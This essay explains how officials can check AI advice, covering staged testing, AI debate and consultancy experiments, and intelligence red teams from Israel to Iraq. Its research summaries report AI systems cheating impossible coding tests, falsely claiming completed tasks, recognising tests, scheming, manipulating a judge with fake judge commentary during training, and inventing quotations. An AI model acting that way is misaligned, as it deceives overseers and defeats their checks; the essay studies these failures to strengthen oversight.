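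Carlsmith also points out that an employer's review of an employee's code may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. The review may be good enough if the employer has other reasons to think the employee is honest. People often have such reasons to trust their colleagues, but Carlsmith expects them to be harder to get for AI.

### Building trust in stages

A natural way to get evidence about an AI is to test it on questions people can answer before relying on it for slightly harder ones. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can mark only the first two. They train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3.

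The ministry might first ask the AI for last year's patient numbers, which the ministry has on file. It could then ask for journey times that an official can measure, and later for forecasts of next quarter's attendance. It would give weight to the AI's opinion on whether fewer, larger clinics will improve people's health over ten years only after those steps.

These tests need to be larger than people may expect. If the AI answers fifty randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate on questions of that kind could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

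The answers must be new to the AI as well, because it could otherwise repeat what it had read. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest using research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends, and problems that an expert can mark but a non-expert can't. Non-experts then judge the AI's work with various kinds of help, and the expert's marks show which kinds helped. A ministry could do something similar by giving junior staff old merger plans whose results its senior planners know.

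### When nobody has the answers

Staged trust becomes harder when people run out of questions whose answers they can check. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) discusses this problem for AI tools that help people work out what is true. To make such a tool very good, its developers need *ground truth*, a dependable signal of which answers are right. Coding has plenty of it, because programmers can run a program and see whether it works, and Forethought thinks this is partly why AI has become so good at coding. Developers can also check forecasts against what happens, although they may have to wait decades for long-range ones.

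Conceptual questions are much harder. An explanation can feel satisfying without making anything clearer, and people are bad at telling the difference right away. If developers reward an AI for explanations that people find helpful, they may get a persuasive AI instead of an accurate one.

People can supply the missing judgements themselves, but this becomes relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other work. Forethought points out that having an AI supply them instead starts a regress, because somebody then has to make sure that subtle errors in the first AI shrink rather than compound as the process continues. Suppose the ministry uses one AI to grade another's plans, and the grader has never learned that roads flood. The second AI will learn to write plans that ignore flooding, and if it goes on to grade a third, the ministry will have three AIs whose agreement doesn't show whether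 the error is shrinking or growing.

Forethought also worries about *trust lock-in*, in which people come to depend on an untrustworthy tool that keeps recommending itself. An early, mediocre product could hold its position this way, especially if its maker profits when it criticizes competing products. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, but says it has no clear picture of how to solve the ground-truth problem.

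### When good results do not carry over

Success on questions that people can check may not carry over to questions they can't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well an AI's skill transfers to a task if nobody can evaluate its performance on that task. They imagine training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may become excellent at predicting their results and still design a poor experiment.

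Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when tasks become too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. The figures suggest that a clean record on solvable problems is a poor guide to what a model will do when it can't find a real solution. They don't show how often either model cheats in ordinary work, because nobody could have solved these tasks honestly.

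Training may also hide the remaining errors. If reviewers reward the answers they approve of, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. The AI's later work can then look better to them than it is.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks that studying how AI behaves as tasks get harder can be extremely powerful evidence, at least if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. The disagreement is partly about how far the final extrapolation goes. If the ministry uses last quarter's attendance to predict next quarter's, it will soon find out whether it was wrong. Using attendance to predict health in ten years is a much bigger extrapolation, and the old clinics will be gone by the time the results arrive.

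### When the adviser recognises a test

An AI may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI working as a researcher that writes a test for *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden objective, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The file name reveals the test's purpose to any model that sees it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, but other clues are harder to remove. Models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from small signs that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

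A hundred good test results are of little use if the AI recognised every test and behaves well only when it recognises one. The ministry can reduce this risk by mixing questions with known answers into ordinary work, in the same format and with the same untidy records. This also helps with an honest AI, which may do better on neat test cases than on the patchy returns that clinics send in.

Carlsmith accepts that staged testing does not work on an AI that is scheming or otherwise successfully manipulating the evidence about itself. He hopes that better tools for examining a model's internal workings will help. If people could see that an AI was honestly trying to do what they asked, they would have strong evidence about its work even where they couldn't judge the work itself. But he adds that some AIs might learn to manipulate their internal states too.

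Some proposals would use each generation of AI to help show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works only if the first generation isn't scheming. No earlier AI in the chain can provide evidence of that, so people have to get it some other way.

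## The view that opposing AI advocates can expose bad advice: debate and consultancy

Goldman thought a novice could learn something by watching two experts argue, but a minister who consults a single AI has no argument to watch. In *debate*, a second AI argues for a different answer, and a judge who knows less than either AI decides who wins. If the minister's AI has hidden or missed something, its opponent has a reason to point it out, so she may not need to trust either of them.

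Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a method for training AI. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a way to take advice safely from very capable AI, which is closer to what a ministry would want it for.

### How a debate runs

In the original version of debate, two AIs receive the same question. Each states an answer, and both may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass.

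Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After the first two statements, the judge might have thought Bali was obviously better because he had forgotten about the passport. The debate stays short because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's last statement instead of listing every beach and temperature.

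If training on such games makes AIs honest, their users can take the first answer without a debate. A ministry that buys a finished AI can't rely on that, so it would have to hold a debate about each plan it wanted to check. Most experiments have tested this second use of debate, with models that weren't specially trained for it.

Experimenters usually pick two answers, one right and one wrong, and assign them to the debaters at random. In the version that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used, the judge begins by stating how likely she thinks each answer is. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the two debaters then take turns until the judge ends the debate, and her score is

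log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who finishes at 80% after two extra rounds scores about −0.42, and a third round would improve her score only if it raised her probability to about 83%. Each debater's score is log₂ of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, so the honest debater does best by convincing her of the truth and the dishonest one by misleading her.

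### Consultancy and the closest model of self-review

In *consultancy*, a single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer without an opponent while the judge asks questions and then decides. In *assigned* consultancy, the experimenters choose the consultant's answer and make it wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of training AI on human approval, where people who can't tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true. They let the consultant write twice as much as each debater, so that the judge had the same amount to read per round.

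In *open* consultancy the AI argues for the answer it considers correct. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, credit this version to the researcher Fabien Roger. Open consultancy is the closest experimental model of a minister who asks an AI about the AI's own plan, because her AI chose the plan and was not told to defend a bad one. The AI is therefore probably right more often than not, but when it is wrong, it is likely to repeat its mistake in the defence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also treats a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as the judge in a consultancy.

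The model is inexact because a consultant is told to persuade the judge, whereas the minister has asked for an honest assessment. If her AI has aims of its own, it may behave more like a consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer.

The choice between assigned and open consultancy also affects how good debate looks by comparison. A judge who always agrees with the AI is right half the time in assigned consultancy, but as often as the AI is in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues accept that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Debate should also beat *direct answering*, in which the judge answers without help, because otherwise the ministry would have no reason to hold a debate.

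### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

The case for debate rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat and the judge doesn't. Alice says, truthfully, that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to claim the animal is a dog, so he says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave some green above or below it, and there is none. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has said, and Alice has to expose only one of his lies. She can finish by revealing a single pixel of the photograph, because Bob can't fake its colour.

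They also tested debate without language, using handwritten digits. A simple program that saw six random pixels of a digit recognised it 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the six pixels, and the dishonest player had to name a false digit at the start, the program chose the honest player's digit in 88.9% of games. Without that rule, the figure was 74.4%, because the dishonest player could switch to another false digit during the game. A ministry could use the same rule by having its adviser put its claims in writing before an opponent sees them.

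The theoretical argument replaces the human judge with a computer program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI may offer it a proof *x*, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who makes a reply *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form

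∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means Alice has some statement *x* that still convinces the judge after every reply *y* Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

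Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can use a debate to catch a false claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her to split the total at 500. There are 95 primes in the lower half and 73 in the upper, so Alice must misstate at least one of these figures to reach 170. Bob points to a false one and asks her to split that half again. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a million numbers they would need about twenty rounds.

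The theorem assumes that both players play perfectly, which in general may take unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know every time which half is false. The judge must also get the last small step right, and somebody must be able to show it to her. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. They present the theorem as an analogy and leave experiments to test whether people are good enough judges.

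In the clinic example, a good opponent would narrow the dispute to whether the river crossing is open in the wettest month. The minister can't settle that by reading the two AIs' arguments, but she now knows where to send an official, and one trip to the river costs much less than an outside review of eleven closures.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate becomes much harder when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments in trials with human debaters and judges. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

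Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. An honest debater says it is a product of smaller primes, and cites a reliable test that shows this without finding them. A dishonest debater denies it, arguing that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X either. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick. They had more trouble with physics puzzles, where for every question they studied, they could construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one.

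The dishonest debater repeatedly picks supporting claims that would each probably be true if his answer were right, but have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He ends up with a long argument that contains several false claims, and he may be as unable as his opponent to tell which ones are false.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. In the approval formula, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.99, so an approval gives almost no evidence that the argument is sound. The opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. The ministry would be in this position if a second AI knew from earlier mergers that the plan's journey times were too short overall, but couldn't tell which of 1,000 stretches of road was responsible.

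*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice can beat him only by showing that his probabilities are wrong. If one claim in 1,000 is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give every claim 99.9%, and Alice can't improve on that. Yet if the claims are independent, these probabilities leave only about a 37% chance that all 1,000 are true, so the judge has no good reason to accept Alice's conclusion.

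This works because Alice, like Bob, does not know where the flaw is. If she could find it with a reasonable amount of computing, Bob would need to be able to find it with a similar amount. The protocol also assumes that an honest argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to its conclusion. Otherwise Bob could give 99.9% to every step of a sound 1,000-step argument and make it look as weak as the false one. Barnes and Christiano had described a similar limit, concluding that people could rely on debate only for arguments small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless they contained many flaws. Prover-estimator debate therefore helps against obfuscation, but an honest adviser whose only argument is long and fragile may still be unable to prove its case.

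### Hidden stories and verified quotations

The early experiments tested whether an opponent helps in practice, mostly with debates far simpler than these. Michael and colleagues gave judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge knew they came from the story. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of assigned consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

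In 91% of cases the judges began within five points of even odds, so their 74% accuracy suggests they learned a great deal even from a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. One likely reason is that he had to quote from the real story. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by ten points. When the researchers used GPT-4 in place of human debaters, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because the model was not yet skilled enough at either arguing or deceiving.

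Their analysis of the errors gives some reason to expect debate to improve with better debaters. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled one might have found. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant might obscure it more often.

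In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests using stories hidden from the judges, with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Research from the same year found the opposite pattern for consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. A ministry that switches to a more capable adviser may therefore find the adviser's mistakes harder to catch by questioning it.

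Much of debate's success in these studies may come from the judge being unable to read the text that the debaters can see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant parts of the text.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with 128 questions of each kind. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 acted as debater and consultant, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. Debate was more accurate than assigned consultancy across the tasks. On questions about a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, also did better with debate than without help. But all of them did best when they could read the article themselves, so if the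 minister can get the road survey, she should read it rather than have two AIs quote from it.

On tasks without hidden text, the advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. Debate gave GPT-3.5 a small but statistically significant improvement, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and worsened Gemma 7B's performance. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly.

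### When the consultant chooses the wrong answer

The most useful result for a decision-maker comes from the open version of the experiment, where Kenton and colleagues found that the consultant convinced judges of wrong answers about as easily as right ones. In the approval formula, *a* and *b* were then nearly equal, so the judge's agreement gave almost no information about whether the consultant was right.

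In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges sided with the first debater less often than they had with the consultant. Compared with consultancy, they were slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right but much more accurate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide this improvement. The consultant chose correctly on 84% of the questions that had no hidden article. Suppose a judge in consultancy accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers. Her verdicts are correct about 77% of the time, and an answer she accepts has an 84% chance of being right, the same as before she judged it. If debate leads her to accept 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, her accuracy hardly changes, at about 78%, but an answer she accepts now has an 88% chance of being right. She also rejects more good advice, which a ministry might tolerate for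 a decision as hard to reverse as closing a clinic.

The result has limits. The judges were language models, and to study consultants that pick their own side, the researchers kept the assigned consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave on its own, instead of running new conversations. Questions the consultant gets wrong are also likely to be harder than average, which makes its mistakes harder for any judge to notice.

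Elasky and colleagues returned to open consultancy in 2026 with newer models and no hidden text. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A *proposer* gave an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of the same model acted as *critic* and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers gave equal weight to the judges' performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

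The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. A second consultant did not close the gap on the programming tasks, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more to read.

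The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held when OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B was the judge. In reviewed transcripts of its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A minister could make the same mistake by treating a second AI's report as a verdict rather than a list of things to check.

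In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One good critique may therefore be nearly as useful to a ministry as a full debate, at least on problems like these, where a careful judge can check the critic's objections.

### Human judges and current models

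Few officials choose between computer programs, so experiments with human judges may be more relevant to them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after AI debates than after AI consultancies, although the benefit was greater for those with mainstream views. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. This matters because decision-makers who become surer of a wrong answer are less likely to look for another check.

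Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements before and after the exchange. The researchers also tested AI judges without giving them any particular belief in the cases shown here.

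| Judge | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Assigned consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Assigned consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who saw a debate is hard to attribute to chance, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing at random. The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table. The debate and consultancy groups started ten points apart and finished nine points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each, a nine-point gap could be due to chance.

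Combining several people's verdicts by vote did better, reaching 62.5%, or 65.3% when the votes of more confident judges counted for more. Group discussion after the debate did not improve the results. A ministry that uses debate might therefore have several officials read the exchange and write down their verdicts before they meet.

The table's results for AI judges give no general reason to leave the verdict to another model. GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma-3-4B got much worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest debate may help most when it provides information the judge lacks. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain than the human judges.

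### When the better arguer wins

A judge can also side with the more persuasive debater instead of the more truthful one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or repeated emphasis on the first information given. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. This figure may overstate the effect of an average trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

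Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. A ministry can easily guard against an order effect by giving half its readers the exchange in the opposite order.

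Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Careful readers may both notice such evidence and judge better, so the figures don't prove that looking for it would help everyone. Still, they fit the results from hidden stories, where judges had genuine quotations.

Training can make persuasion a bigger problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its answer. Without an opponent, the Gemini model learned to manipulate the judge, for example by adding commentary written as if it came from the judge. It did this in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training, and the judge approved more of its answers even as fewer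 of them were correct.

Adding a critic largely prevented this. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near that level as training continued. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length. With a weaker judge, even a critic with such a limit invented quotations from the other side, and the judge often believed them. A minister who holds a debate should therefore have someone check every quotation, as the software did in the story experiments.

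### Two copies with the same blind spot

Irving and colleagues suggested using the same model for both debaters so that neither could overwhelm the other, but two copies may share the same mistakes. If the ministry has a second copy of its AI debate the first using the same map, they may argue about staffing and costs while both assume that the crossing is open all year.

Copies can still catch some of each other's errors. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a copy of the proposer and often helped, because the models were better at checking answers than at producing them. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own but correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, which would give a decision-maker two approvals of the same bad advice.

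Agreement after a discussion can be equally misleading. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of AI agents discussed rough numerical estimates without a judge. In teams of five, discussion reduced the spread of estimates by 61% to 93%, but the teams were only 2% to 8% more accurate than a single agent.

Using different models may help, although their errors can also be correlated. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which discussion among copies of one model was not effective and mixing model families brought the largest gain. It also cites evidence that an AI judge can favour a debater built on the same model, so a ministry that uses two different AI advisers should not use another copy of either one to judge between them.

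Carro and colleagues saw a similar difference among AI judges who discussed a debate in groups of three. The researchers gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In groups that mixed different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. But the judges in the mixed groups also had different invented personalities, so using different models may not fully explain the improvement.

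The ministry could instead order the second AI to argue against the plan whatever it thinks of it. An AI that believes the crossing is open might then raise the possibility of a flood because it needs an objection. But it would also find objections to a good plan. Kenton and colleagues saw this in 2026, when their critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems even though they had instructed it to confirm correct solutions. An objection made on orders is weak evidence against the plan, and the same is true when it comes from a human devil's advocate. The minister still has to send someone to the river to check.

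## The view that dissent must be organised among people: red teams in intelligence analysis

Governments relied on advisers they could not check long before AI. A prime minister cannot inspect a foreign army, so she depends on an intelligence service. If she asks whether its assessment is sound, the people who reply are often the ones who wrote it. Since the 1970s, several services have tried to address this by assigning some of their own staff to disagree. A *red team* is a group that challenges a judgement or plan, or thinks through a situation as an enemy would.

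Supporters of red teams think an objection is most useful when it comes from a person who has seen the evidence and whom the decision-maker has to answer. If they are right, a minister who doubts her AI's plan needs a second AI less than she needs officials with the time and standing to challenge the plan. Intelligence agencies have fifty years of experience with this, but the public record is skewed towards failures, because official inquiries expose them while successes tend to stay secret.

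### Israel's devil's advocates

The original devil's advocate worked for the Catholic Church. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the post to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century. The advocate argued against declaring a candidate a saint, and the candidate's supporters had to answer his objections before the case could go ahead.

Intelligence services took up the idea after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could reach Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Its analysts saw troops massing but explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recounts that the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a remedy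 and the army set up a devil's advocate unit. The unit's Aramaic name, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "the opposite is more likely". American intelligence had also missed the signs, and Marchio describes a little-known attempt to start a devil's advocacy programme within it.

Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division of Israeli military intelligence, describes a unit in which experienced officers write papers that contradict the main assessments (*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, 2007). The papers, some of which cover dangers that the rest of the service thinks unlikely, go directly to the head of military intelligence and other major decision-makers. The aim is to "encourage doubts" among both analysts and the leaders they advise, according to a 2018 abstract by Eyal Pascovich in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*.

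In September 2023, the prevailing view in Israel was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted to keep things quiet. The unit's head disputed this four times in the three weeks before the attack of 7 October, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relies on a Channel 12 television report. The officer sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, made the same case at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated it the next day to the head of military intelligence. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, largely because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, but the prevailing view did not change.

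This account comes from a letter that the officer wrote in December, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a motive to recall giving a warning. But many people received the notes, so a false claim about them would be easy to expose. It is harder to judge how much weight the warnings deserved at the time, because the unit's job was to contradict the consensus, and an objection made on orders is weak evidence that the consensus is wrong.

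A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, gave a more specific warning in an email to senior intelligence officers, writing that Hamas's attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, quotes this email alongside a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant was sincere and had evidence but lacked rank, whereas the head of the devil's advocate unit could reach the country's leaders, who knew that disagreeing with them was part of the job.

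The Cipher Brief reports that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, but a bigger one might not have helped. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that psychological and organisational explanations overlook the role of political leaders, whose priorities help determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. By that argument, a health minister who has already promised the savings from closing clinics may ignore a good objection, however well her ministry has organised its dissent.

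### Team B and the choice of challengers

In the mid-1970s critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. A board of outside advisers to the president pressed for a competing assessment, and in 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed. Government analysts formed Team A. Team B consisted of three panels of outsiders, who saw the same secret evidence. Two panels studied Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. The organisers deliberately filled it with people who took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the official one.

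Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Some of the panel's forecasts were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel also investigated whether the Soviet Union could detect submarines without using sound. It found no such system in service, but suggested that one might have been deployed anyway. If even the absence of evidence counts in favour of a claim, the inquiry comes close to what Titelbaum called a no-lose investigation.

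Team B's errors don't show that Team A was right, because a 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had therefore been pushing for higher estimates when the existing ones were already too high. Nobody had appointed a panel of people who suspected the estimates were too high, which might have caught the mistake.

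A ministry could do the same thing on a smaller scale by picking five officials who oppose all clinic closures to review a closure plan. Their verdict would be about as predictable as the AI's approval of its own work.

Just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell, a small standing team with a wider brief. It chose many of its own topics and could publish without the agreement of other offices, which matters because seeking agreement tends to soften dissent. In a 2010 memo that WikiLeaks published, the Red Cell considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such papers may help readers imagine more possibilities, but they often don't address a particular assessment, so nobody has to defend or change one in response. The Red Cell did not prevent American intelligence's worst mistake about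 Iraq, which came a year after the team was created.

### One source that looked like several

In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no active programmes and no significant stocks. The agencies were wrong partly because analysts counted the same source more than once and mistook the repetition for confirmation.

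One example involved forged papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Italian military intelligence began passing reports of such a deal to other services in late 2001. A year later an Italian journalist gave copies of the papers themselves to the American embassy in Rome. An American intelligence official described this to the Los Angeles Times in 2006 as "the same bad information coming in different doors". An analyst in Washington could see the claim in an Italian report, in another agency's summary of that report, and in what looked like original documents.

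International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who were looking for an Iraqi nuclear programme, received copies of the papers early in 2003 and soon recognised them as forgeries. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years before. The inspectors detected the forgery because they examined the papers instead of counting the reports about them. The British government still maintained that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and an official review in 2004 defended the claim, arguing that it also rested on other intelligence.

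The other example was a single informant, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American military intelligence issued almost 100 reports based on what the Germans passed on. The Germans would not let American officers question him freely. Only one American official met him before the war, and that official came away with doubts.

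Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, cited four sources for the laboratories in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003. Most of the detail came from Curveball. American military intelligence had already identified another of the four as a fabricator, but nobody connected that warning with the speech. The chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee later said Curveball had supplied 98% of the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

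AI can create the same illusion even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose the health ministry's AI tells an official that the river crossing is open all year. The official puts this in a memo, the transport department copies it into a briefing, and a consultant cites the briefing in a report that the ministry publishes online. Six months later a colleague has doubts and asks an AI search tool, which finds the briefing and the report and answers yes, citing both, although nobody has checked the crossing.

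Something like this happened on Wikipedia in 2008, when a student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Several British newspapers and a University of Chicago book then used the name, and a careful reader could have cited any of them to support the original joke.

An AI answer may be even harder to trace. An official who pastes an AI's sentence into a memo usually removes the only sign of where it came from. Two officials who ask the same model the same question will probably get differently worded answers, and may take them for two opinions. The ministry can protect itself by asking, for each claim its plan depends on, who first observed the fact and how. If all three memos lead back to the AI, the ministry has one source and still has to find out where the AI got the claim.

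### Dissent as a legal duty

The Iraq failure helped persuade Congress to make challenging intelligence judgements a legal requirement. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carry out "alternative analysis", which it equates with red-team analysis, "as appropriate". *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the Act as a mandate for *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step methods for testing a judgement. In practice, agencies have a good deal of freedom. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, about a third said they never used the techniques.

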